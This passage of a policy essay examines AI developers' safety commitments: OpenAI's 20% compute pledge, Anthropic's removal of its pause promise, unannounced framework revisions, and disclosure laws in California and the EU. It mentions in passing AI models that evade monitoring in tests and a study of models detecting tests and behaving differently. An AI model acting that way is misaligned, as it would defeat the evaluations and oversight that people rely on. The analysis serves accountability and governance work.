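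The most useful evidence would be where the refused compute went, but nobody outside OpenAI knows. If it went to training the next product, the case that OpenAI reneged would be strong. If it went to superintelligence research in other teams, OpenAI might have been keeping its promise while treating one team badly.

The public record shows that the promise was badly specified, and makes reneging plausible but doesn't prove it. Both explanations could be true, because OpenAI had set no schedule, so its executives could refuse one request after another without announcing that they were abandoning the pledge. A clause that stated what the 20% was measured against, set yearly minimums and defined eligible work would have forced them to choose between keeping the pledge and openly abandoning it.

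OpenAI's internal records could probably settle the matter. An inventory from July 2023 would establish the total from which the 20% should be calculated, and a dated plan from that summer would show whether the company intended to provide most of the compute late. Outsiders would also need the quarterly budgets by project, the reasons for each refusal and the names of the projects that received the chips instead. The refusals would look much less damning if OpenAI had planned to give the team little compute in its first year. If it had planned a substantial early share and executives gave that share to product work, they would have done what the pledge was meant to prevent. The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI could then publish a final count of the compute it had spent on superintelligence alignment, separately from its other safety work.

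## Was Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment justified?

In February 2026, Anthropic removed the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That promise was not a safety reallocation, because it committed the company to pause rather than to move staff or computing power to safety work. But Anthropic explained its reasons in enough detail for outsiders to test them one by one, whereas OpenAI gave no public explanation of why its Superalignment team received so little computing power.

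### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of the policy in September 2023. It sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the safety levels US laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models that existed then. Level 3 would cover models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs that they could replicate themselves without human help. Each level required safeguards against misuse and theft. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", where scaling means making models more capable.

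Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It said that even if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, the same risk would not be acceptable in its own. It could imagine loosening the rules substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, but Anthropic expected most amendments to be small.

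In its statement *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic told the British government that the pause was perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy and that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024, in version 2.0. Under a new footnote, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, point out that this footnote made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle. Yet in May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling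 Policy* (2025) still opened by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February, the day the company announced it. It has no general commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that developers be able to show, once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, that even attackers backed by leading states are unlikely to steal their models. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard alone. At that stage, it plans to run ambitious security research projects, monitor all its critical AI development and test its models for bad behaviour.

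The company also dropped a requirement that would have applied once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Under it, the company would have had to make a positive case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Version 3.0 recommends that the industry make a similar argument, but only at a higher level of capability.

Anthropic kept the Level 3 safeguards it had activated in May 2025 and promised to maintain or improve them regardless of what competitors did. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic lowered no existing protection. It did, however, weaken its promise of stronger protection later.

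Anthropic still makes two narrower promises to delay. If it develops a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it can too. Neither condition is likely to apply often, because leads among US developers are short and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either is met.

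Version 3.0 added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The Roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic doesn't treat as binding but will publicly grade itself on. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some used only internally, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. Outside experts must review a report if it covers highly capable models and omits information readers need to judge the risk. No model had reached that level of capability when Anthropic announced the change.

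By July 2026 the company had amended the policy four more times without restoring the commitment. According to the update notes from Anthropic (2026), the company used version 3.1 in April to clarify that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in other cases too, but it could keep that promise by considering a pause and then carrying on.

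Version 3.4 also changed the definition of "highly capable", which determines when the remaining promises to delay apply. One way to meet the definition is for AI to double the overall rate of progress. AI assistance that merely offsets a slowdown from other causes doesn't count. The definition could soon matter, given the speed-up METR found at Anthropic, although METR used a different baseline.

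### Who gave which reasons

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said the old policy had succeeded in some ways. The policy had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic thought the higher safety levels had become unworkable.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave a longer explanation the same day, speaking for himself and not the company. He had helped METR design the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He took significant responsibility for the change and said he had been pushing for it for about a year. His main reason was that the old policy had design flaws. He didn't think current systems posed a high catastrophic risk, and he denied that the change was a response to one. He also said he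 had known for some time that sufficient regulation was unlikely, so the change didn't come from a recent realisation of that.

In its introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic emphasizes a different reason for the new approach, a collective action problem among competing developers. The two accounts overlap, because Karnofsky considers a promise to pause unilaterally to be one of the flaws. But the difference affects how well the change is justified, because a company can discover a design flaw by trying out a policy, whereas Anthropic already knew about its competitors when it wrote this one.

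The reasons given in the two accounts concern difficulty or competition. Neither account claims that the danger has fallen, which would have been the easiest reason to accept.

| Stated ground | Kind of reason | Could Anthropic have foreseen it in 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold | Difficulty | Yes, though perhaps not how long the uncertainty would last |
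| One company can't achieve the strongest safeguards alone | Difficulty | Yes, and it did |
| The requirements distorted safety work | Difficulty | Partly |
| Rivals would move ahead during a pause | Competition | Yes, and it wrote an exception |
| Governments have not regulated | Competition | Partly |

### Difficulty as a reason not to pause

Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk from them is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had similar trouble measuring how well its models could do AI research. Two weeks before the rewrite, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an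 entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked.

In 2023 Anthropic warned that testing for dangerous capabilities was a young field, so it planned to set its tests to give early warning. If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training while it investigated. Under this original policy, an unclear result called for more caution. Anthropic followed that approach in May 2025, when it activated the Level 3 safeguards without proof that its models needed them.

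The ambiguous period does seem to have lasted longer than people expected. Karnofsky had expected a company crossing a threshold to have strong evidence to show governments. Nine months after Anthropic activated the Level 3 safeguards, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He fears that a company stopping work in those circumstances would look alarmist and merely encourage its competitors. If he's right, a pause would do less to persuade others than Anthropic had hoped, but it would still prevent Anthropic from building a model that might be dangerous.

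The company's argument about unachievable safeguards has a similar weakness. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The report describes RAND's highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". But even for highly capable models, version 3.0 recommends security only roughly matching the level below. Karnofsky claims more broadly that Anthropic could plausibly protect its models from state-backed attackers in time only by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting its business so much that the effect would be similar. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years.

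A bottleneck can justify cutting a promised safety share, but it can't justify dropping Anthropic's promise to pause, because Anthropic promised to pause if it could not get its safeguards ready in time.

Anthropic had also foreseen the problem. It wrote in 2023 that higher levels might require research breakthroughs, and it now says it recognised then that some later safeguards might be impossible for one company. It hoped that governments would be helping by then. But it may not have foreseen how long a pause would be likely to last. A company could sincerely promise to stop for several months without meaning to stop for five years. That would justify adding a time limit, but it's a weak reason to remove the whole commitment.

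The strongest evidence from experience is Karnofsky's account of how the policy affected work inside the company. He thinks it helped make Anthropic's models much harder to trick into assisting with weapons, because staff across many departments knew that the company had publicly committed to this goal. Preparation for Level 4, by contrast, lacked urgency because its goals seemed abstract and out of reach. He also worries that focusing on preventing the theft of model weights drew effort away from ordinary security improvements. He concludes that a company works hardest towards targets that are ambitious but achievable.

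This would justify replacing some safeguards with better ones, as the first version of the policy allowed. It's less clear that it justifies removing the consequence of not having safeguards. Karnofsky says there was enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed the higher thresholds, because crossing one could have forced a damaging pause. He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But the promise was meant to guard against such pressure, and Anthropic could have responded by letting someone else decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

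Karnofsky expects the company to report danger more candidly now that doing so no longer obliges it to stop. That is plausible, but the company may also release dangerous models that it would have held back before. Suppose four of a company's next ten models are dangerous. Under the old policy, pressure might lead the company to admit that only one is dangerous and hold it back, while releasing the other three. Under the new policy, it might admit that all four are dangerous and release them anyway. Outsiders would learn more, but they would be safer only if someone acted on the reports. Anthropic complains that governments have been slow to act, which makes this trade-off less attractive.

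### Rivals and regulation

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the careless developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were racing ahead. As with a safety share, this argument is a better excuse when a rival has already released the same dangerous ability than when the danger comes from the developer's own systems. Version 3.0 removed the general promise to pause in both cases.

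Anthropic had also addressed competition twice before. In 2023 it refused to treat rivals' dangerous models as an excuse, except in an extreme emergency. In 2024 it allowed itself to respond if a rival was crossing a threshold without proper safeguards. If that had happened by February 2026, Anthropic could have invoked the clause, and readers of the policy could hardly have called it a breach. But Anthropic admits in version 3.0 that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it removed the promise before the circumstances covered by its own exception had occurred.

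Williams and Freund describe the result as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and lower them if rivals failed to adopt similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. So if Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, it can now continue without the safeguards that the old policy required it to keep.

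Karnofsky considered waiting until the company needed the exception and thinks this could have been reasonable. He decided against it partly because staff would have had to follow two incompatible plans, one for achievable improvements and another for whatever would make the risk very low. He also doubted that invoking the exception would alarm anyone; other companies might instead learn that they could abandon safety promises as soon as those became inconvenient.

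The lack of regulation is part of the argument about competition, because Anthropic wants laws that would also bind its rivals. It had hoped that governments would see the danger as models improved. Instead, it says, politicians came to prioritise competitiveness and economic growth. Nobody could have predicted this with confidence in 2023, but Anthropic had not made its promise conditional on government help.

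Critics also question how hard the company tried to get that help. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's own reasoning should have led it to campaign harder for strong rules. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter quoted by thezvi, argues that political will depends partly on what leading developers tell the public, and accuses Amodei of having dismissed the idea of a pause in his earlier writing. If McInnis is right, Anthropic helped create the conditions it later cited. Amodei has since called for legal limits on the pace of AI development.

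### The case that people relied on the promise

Most prominent critics do not say that Anthropic should have kept the old policy no matter what. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called it "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He and thezvi object that Anthropic benefited from people believing the promise and should now face consequences for breaking it.

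Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said Anthropic would pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. In a public exchange quoted by thezvi, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger rebuked a critic who thought the conditions for a pause were unclear, and pointed to the commitment in bold type. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy's conditions were clear, not that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka's account of private conversations is harder to check, but the company's statement to the British government also makes the commitment sound firm.

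Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argues that Anthropic used the apparent firmness of its commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and promote voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agrees that the policy played some role in recruitment, and says that the original text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound far firmer than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement that deserves criticism, including of himself. But he disputes the point about regulation, because he thinks the policy was meant to show governments that such rules could work.

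The critics also see a pattern. Ruben Bloom says that Anthropic employees reassured him in 2022 that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did, they pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, says that as far as he can recall, AI companies have reneged every time a promise of expensive safety measures came due, with one partial exception concerning DeepMind's founder. Because he is relying on memory, he is likely to miss promises that companies quietly kept. He might well count OpenAI's 20% pledge, which looks like reneging but isn't a proven case. Still, someone who has heard two successive assurances from the same company has good reason to discount a third.

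Anthropic's defenders reply, correctly, that the company always reserved the right to revise the policy, as anyone who read the document could have known. But readers couldn't tell from that right alone which revisions to expect. Anthropic had said that it expected mostly small ones, and had described a substantial loosening as an emergency measure.

Karnofsky also argues that people should judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that it is wrong to loosen a promise, because otherwise companies will become afraid to admit mistakes. This is a real drawback of punishing honest revisions, but thezvi points out that public anger was the main thing enforcing the policy. A company loses very little by withdrawing a promise if nobody objects. Critics can recognise that a company has corrected a mistake and still put less trust in its next commitment.

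### Whether open withdrawal was the best choice

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believes it would then have fallen behind and lost its ability to do safety research. It could have formally kept the promise and used the exception when a pause was due, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could withdraw the promise openly and introduce other measures. They prefer open withdrawal, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

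Even thezvi agrees that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later or rewriting the policy just before a release. Anthropic says it could have defined the Level 4 and 5 safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy. OpenAI, by contrast, kept the 20% figure but broadened what counted towards it.

Openly withdrawing a promise is clearly better than secretly breaking it, but withdrawal is justified only if it is also better than narrowing the promise. Anthropic could have limited the length of any pause or kept the commitment only for dangers from its own systems. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals. That would have moved resources to safety and probably been much cheaper than a pause. Anthropic could also have promised to require board approval before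 releasing any model above a certain level of capability.

Critics also worry that rivals could cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without publishing anything comparable to its Risk Reports. Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Chris Painter of METR worries that without a fixed point at which work must stop, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

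### How far the evidence goes

The public record supports revising the policy in early 2026. Anthropic had learned that its thresholds were hard to apply and that some requirements misdirected effort. It had good reason to rewrite both, and to say openly that it no longer expected to keep its promise to pause.

On the published evidence, Anthropic's reasons do not justify removing its general commitment to pause. It had foreseen that it might be unable to build the safeguards and that rivals might not wait. The advance-endorsement test is whether Anthropic would have been willing in 2023 to announce that it would pause only if it had a clear lead or its rivals had comparable safeguards. That seems unlikely, because it told readers then that rivals' models were no excuse and told the British government that it was acting unilaterally. The 2024 clause came closer to such an announcement, but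 it applied only if a rival was crossing a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

It is much less certain whether the removal was also opportunistic. Competition is among the stated reasons, and the timing fits opportunism, since the company was finding it harder to show that its models remained below a threshold that would have imposed new duties. But the timing also fits an honest wish to change course before the company had to act on its promise. Karnofsky wanted the change a year earlier, so it is less likely to have been a sudden reaction to one product or funding round.

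That year also counts against Anthropic. Thomas says that staff could read early discussion of a new approach from January 2025 and drafts similar to the final policy for at least three months before its release. During 2025 the company kept publishing versions of the policy that described a firm public commitment. The change was only a proposal until the board approved it, which thezvi reports happened very shortly before the announcement. But people who joined Anthropic in 2025 because of the pause commitment might have chosen differently if they had known that the person leading work on the policy wanted to remove the commitment.

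Dated drafts and board papers could show which arguments persuaded the directors and whether they discussed a narrower promise. Anthropic's model assessment records could show whether any team had expected a model to cross a threshold soon. Anthropic's later conduct also matters. thezvi promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant sacrifice, and the delay of November 2026 is at least a step in that direction. Karnofsky says he has a private document on when he thinks a company should pause alone, and he has considered adapting it for publication. If he does, outsiders could compare Anthropic's later decisions with it.

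## What must a developer disclose when it changes a promise?

Anthropic explained at length why it removed its pause commitment, but it did not mention some of the other changes in version 3.0 of its policy. For example, it silently dropped its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than Level 2 provides. *Silent Revision*, a September 2026 study by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, counts 86 material changes in that revision, including 27 that Anthropic gave no hint of in its account.

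### How much change goes unannounced

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with each company's own account of each revision. Five developers have published only one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the other seven and traced 710 commitment instances, counting a commitment once for each comparison in which it appeared.

A change is material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly the wording binds the company, what the company will disclose or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence at the same strength is not. Zhu then classifies changes by what someone would learn from the company's account alone. A change is *announced* if the reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is *partly announced*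 if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without saying how it changed. It is *silent* if the account mentions neither the commitment nor its group. Posts by employees speaking for themselves, such as Karnofsky's on version 3.0, don't count as the company's account.

Meta, for instance, used to promise not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. It now allows release with safeguards, and it disclosed this in its change log. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve, but it described this in its log only as "adjusting the update cadence", so Zhu codes the change as partly announced. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to test its models. The next version left outside testing to the company's discretion, and OpenAI did not list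 this among the twelve items in its change log.

In October 2024, well before version 3.0, Anthropic also silently replaced its general promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it couldn't put the Level 3 safeguards in place immediately. Zhu found no mention of this in the change log. Version 2.2 still promised to pause training until security was adequate, so the commitment had narrowed but not disappeared.

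Companies published an account of eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes.

| How the company reported the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 140 | 36% |
| Partly announced | 134 | 34% |
| Silent | 118 | 30% |

The silent revision rate is 64% under a strict standard, which treats partly announced changes as silent, and 30% under a lenient one. The lenient standard might satisfy a regulator with time to compare two documents, because the regulator can use a partial announcement to find the changes. Someone deciding whether to accept a job would probably read only the announcement, so the strict rate better reflects that person's experience. Both rates also depend on the unit of counting, and fall to 49% and 20% when Zhu groups changes by section of the document.

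Longer explanations were not reliably more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but clearly announced only 28 of the 86 changes. Companies that listed more separate items tended to leave less unclear, though eight revisions are too few to establish this. A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, discloses changes much more completely. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions but not for version 3.0. Zhu checked the redline for version 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes. The two summaries published with it left out one of the five and didn't give the direction of another.

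### Whether companies are quieter about weakening a promise

Of the 306 material changes developers made to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a list of recommendations. If a developer promised what it expected to turn out best, its later changes should not be so one-sided.

These figures overstate the evidence of temptation, however. The developers also added 173 new commitments. Including those and the strengthened ones, about 250 changes added to what developers promised and 230 took something away. New commitments don't necessarily make up for lost ones, and a third of them come from a single revision by Meta. But 56 of the weakenings also come from a single revision, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Many of those follow from the same decision to drop unilateral commitments, so they amount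 to far fewer than 56 separate signs of reneging. Zhu also counts a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one way and weaker in another. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%.

Developers were also less clear about weakenings than about strengthenings. By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). By the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Developers therefore left out weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but when they mentioned a weakening, they were more often vague about its direction. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by a substantial speedup in AI progress, such as to twice the 2020–2024 rate. It removed the number and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

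The 18-point gap depends on the distinction between announced and partly announced changes, where the coding is least reliable. A Claude model helped Zhu with the first round of coding and later repeated it three times, and two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty cases. On whether a change was announced, those two models' agreement with Zhu's final codes fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to about 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, which makes the strict rate the more reliable finding. No human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who wrote the rules and settled the disagreements. An independent human check would be especially useful because Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, makes Claude.

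Silence also doesn't show that a company meant to hide anything. The people who write change logs may be proud of the new measures and give less thought to the old ones. Zhu has no comparable figures for other industries, so we can't tell whether a strict rate of 64% is unusually high.

Still, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* concludes that outsiders cannot easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakening without change logs and reasons for the changes. Even a complete log may not be enough, because if a company has never said how much risk is acceptable, nobody can tell from its edits whether it has started to accept more. The review scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

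### What the law requires

Governments at first relied on voluntary promises without arranging for anyone to check them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on commitments the White House began collecting in July 2023. The average score was 53%, based on what companies had published by the end of 2024. A low score could mean that a company broke its promise or only that it published no evidence of keeping it.

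A high score is weak evidence about a company's safety share. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, including whether the company advances AI safety research. A company that cut its safety share from 40% to 10% could still get a yes. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, for a period that included the closure of its Superalignment team. The researchers recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies report on what they have done, for example after six months.

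California and the European Union have since begun requiring developers to explain revisions. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

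The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "material modification", so a developer has some room to decide that an edit needs no justification. By Zhu's count, xAI changed 44 commitments in June 2026 and weakened or removed 24 of them, and Zhu found no account of the revision. That doesn't prove xAI broke the law, because Zhu defines a material change for single commitments, while the law's undefined term applies to the whole framework.

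A developer also has 30 days after the change to publish its justification. It can weaken its framework, hire researchers who relied on the old one, and explain itself four weeks later. The duty applies only to the framework, so a developer that promised in a blog post to give safety research a share of its computing power, as OpenAI did in 2023, could abandon that promise without having to publish a justification.

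The EU's rules are in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which was drafted to help developers comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Each time signatories update their safety framework, they must include a change log "describing how and why" they changed it. They must also give the EU's AI Office the full updated text within five business days of approving it. At least once a year, they must assess whether they have followed the framework and give reasons for any failure.

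The AI Office can therefore compare the old and new texts. The public may get only a summary, which the code requires only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The company can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary. Recruits and investors also rely on these promises, but they may see only the summary.

### Saying why and saying what

A *justification* is a developer's reason for changing its framework. An *enumeration* is a list of every commitment it changed and whether each became stronger or weaker. A developer can provide the first without the second. Suppose a developer has promised to spend 40% of its research computing power on safety and report the figure every quarter. It then publishes a new version of its framework and explains, "Safety work now happens in every team, so we have updated how we measure it." That may be true, but an enumeration would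 show that the developer now leaves its largest training runs out of the total, counts work on product reliability as safety, and reports once a year.

California requires developers to disclose only their justification for a change. The EU also requires them to say how the framework changed, but a line like Microsoft's about its "update cadence" arguably meets that requirement. Zhu proposes that the law require a list of the changes, which a redline would provide automatically. However, a redline marks a corrected comma the same way as a deleted promise, and readers must work out for themselves whether each change strengthens or weakens a commitment. Developers could solve this by adding a short list of the commitments that changed and whether each became stronger or weaker.

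There is no sign yet that the duty to justify revisions has made them clearer. The strict silent rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had.

A developer should list its changes and also give its reasons for them. Outsiders need the list to know which changes to ask about, and they need the reasons to apply the advance-endorsement test.

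They also need the old text. Anthropic keeps a change log for its separate compliance framework, but when Zhu looked, the company had withdrawn the first three versions from the site that hosts it, so readers could not check the log against them. In early 2025 Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with an altered file under the same number, so copies downloaded a few weeks apart could differ. The new file dropped the words "match or" from the description of the models covered, a change that appears to exclude any model that equals the best existing ones without surpassing them.

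### What a promised safety share needs

OpenAI changed how it interpreted its 20% compute pledge without changing the wording, so a redline would not have shown it. A developer that promises a share of its compute to safety should therefore disclose changes in how it interprets the promise, as well as edits to the text.

| What to publish | When | What it would have shown about OpenAI's pledge |
|---|---|---|
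| The total from which the share is taken | With the promise | How much computing power 20% was |
| A definition of safety work | With the promise | Whether existing work on ChatGPT counted |
| The actual safety share | Every quarter | Whether the team's access worsened after November 2023 |
| Forecasts of risk and difficulty | With the promise, then on fixed dates | Whether OpenAI had learned anything that justified giving the team less |
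| Every change in wording or interpretation, with its direction and reasons | Before it takes effect | That the company now counted safety work of every kind |

A percentage can change a lot depending on the total used to calculate it. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of computing power, of which 600 run products for customers and 400 go to research. If safety work gets 80 units, its share is 20% of research computing power or 8% of all computing power. The developer could switch from one figure to the other without changing how much safety work gets. It should report people and computing power separately, because 50 safety researchers can't run many experiments without chips.

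Reporting the amount alone would not be enough either. If research computing grows from 400 units to 1,000 the next year while safety computing grows from 80 to 120, the developer can truthfully announce that it has increased safety computing by half, even though safety's share of research computing has fallen from 20% to 12%. OpenAI's 2024 statement that its investment in safety would only increase is compatible with such a decline.

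The developer should report the share of its AI labour spent on safety as an average over the quarter, because it can reassign its AI systems within hours. If it gives safety 10% of its AI labour for 80 days and 90% for the last ten, a reading on the final day would show 90%, even though the quarterly average is 19%.

No definition of safety work will settle every case, since some research, such as teaching models to follow instructions, can make them both safer and more useful. The developer can report such work as a separate category. If 20% of its research is clearly safety work and another 15% serves both purposes, readers know that the safety share lies between 20% and 35%, and can choose the figure that suits their question. If the developer later counts the mixed work as safety work, readers will see that the share that is clearly safety work is still 20%. Whenever the developer changes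 the definition, it should keep reporting the share under the old definition for at least a year.

The advance-endorsement test depends on what the developer foresaw when it made the promise, which outsiders have to guess unless the developer published its forecasts. Suppose a developer promises a safety share of 40% once its models can do half of its research. It publishes three forecasts for that time: its models will evade its monitoring in 10–30% of tests, its nearest rival will be two to four months behind, and its secure testing facility will have room for all its safety researchers. When the time comes, it cuts the share to 30%.

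If a developer cites a rival three months behind as its reason for changing a promise, readers can see that it expected this and made the promise anyway. A finding that its models evade monitoring in only 1% of tests is new information, which might justify reducing what it promised. A testing facility with no free capacity would also be new information.

Very wide forecasts would not protect a developer. If it says that its models could evade monitoring in anything from 0% to 100% of tests, it admits that it foresaw every result and still promised 40% without an exception for any of them. Exaggerating the danger would work better, because an ordinary result would later look like good news. One overestimate could be an honest mistake, so outsiders could detect exaggeration only over several rounds of forecasts, where honest errors should fall on both sides.

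The EU code offers a partial precedent. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They may give a range of dates or a set of probabilities. So developers can evidently forecast when their models will become more dangerous, but the code doesn't require them to forecast how hard safety research will be, which is needed to assess a claimed bottleneck.

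### Cheap reasons

Disclosing only a paragraph of reasons would add little, because a plausible justification is easy to write, especially for a company with a good legal department. California's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and a false safety share might well qualify. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a $1 million penalty is small for a company with billions in revenue.

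A false reason is harder to invent when the developer has to fit it to figures it has already published and others it must publish over the following years. Suppose a developer says that it is cutting its safety share because its testing facility is full. Its earlier forecasts show whether it expected the facility to fill up. Its quarterly figures show whether the cut began when that happened or two months before, when a rival launched a product. Later figures will show whether the share recovers after a second facility opens.

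A specific reason also limits the excuses a developer can make later. If the developer attributes the whole cut to the facility, it can't easily claim next year that the danger had been falling all along. A vague reason rules out fewer excuses, so readers should give it less weight.

These disclosures would not expose a lie about something only the developer can see. The developer could misstate the share of its resources that goes to safety or misreport its test results, and outsiders could not tell a consistent set of false figures from a true one. Someone with access to the developer's records would have to check the figures.

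### Commercial secrets

Developers may object that disclosing allocation figures would help their rivals. Wang and colleagues accept that companies can have good security or commercial reasons to withhold information, but they think most could disclose more without harming themselves.

A percentage on its own reveals fairly little, because it hides the total. But if a developer says that 15% of its researchers work on safety and mentions elsewhere that this is 120 people, a rival can work out that it employs 800 researchers. The developer can avoid this by publishing only the percentage. Rivals might also infer from a sudden fall in the share of computing power used for safety that a large training run has begun. Publishing routine figures three months late would make that inference less useful, provided that the developer still had to immediately announce any decision to lower the promised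 share.

Rounding the figures is a worse solution, because a developer that reports only that its share is "between 30% and 40%" can cut it by almost ten points without changing its report.

Regulators could receive more detail than the public. Under the EU code, the AI Office already receives the full text of each framework, and developers send California confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. California also lets a developer remove trade secrets from what it publishes. The developer must keep the original for five years and describe the kind of information removed and the reason, as far as it can without revealing the secret. The same rule would suit safety shares, because readers would at least know that a figure existed and a later reviewer could find it.

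Disclosure can solve secrecy of this kind. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares it with a harder problem, in which an AI model detects a test and behaves differently, so that even full access to the model doesn't reveal what it would do outside the test. The distinction is a hypothesis based on one analyst's ratings of six cases. But it suggests that outsiders should trust a developer's safety share, once someone has checked it, more than its evidence that the danger has fallen, because the share comes from ordinary records of staff and computing power, while the evidence may depend on tests that the models can detect.

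Developers also publish allocation figures when it suits them, as OpenAI did with its 20% pledge and Anthropic with its November staff moves. A company that recruits people by advertising the share of resources it will give to safety has a weak case for hiding the actual share after they arrive. If it can't publish the figure, it should say so when it makes the promise, so that recruits know they won't be able to check whether it is kept.

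## Can the grounds for revision be fixed in advance?

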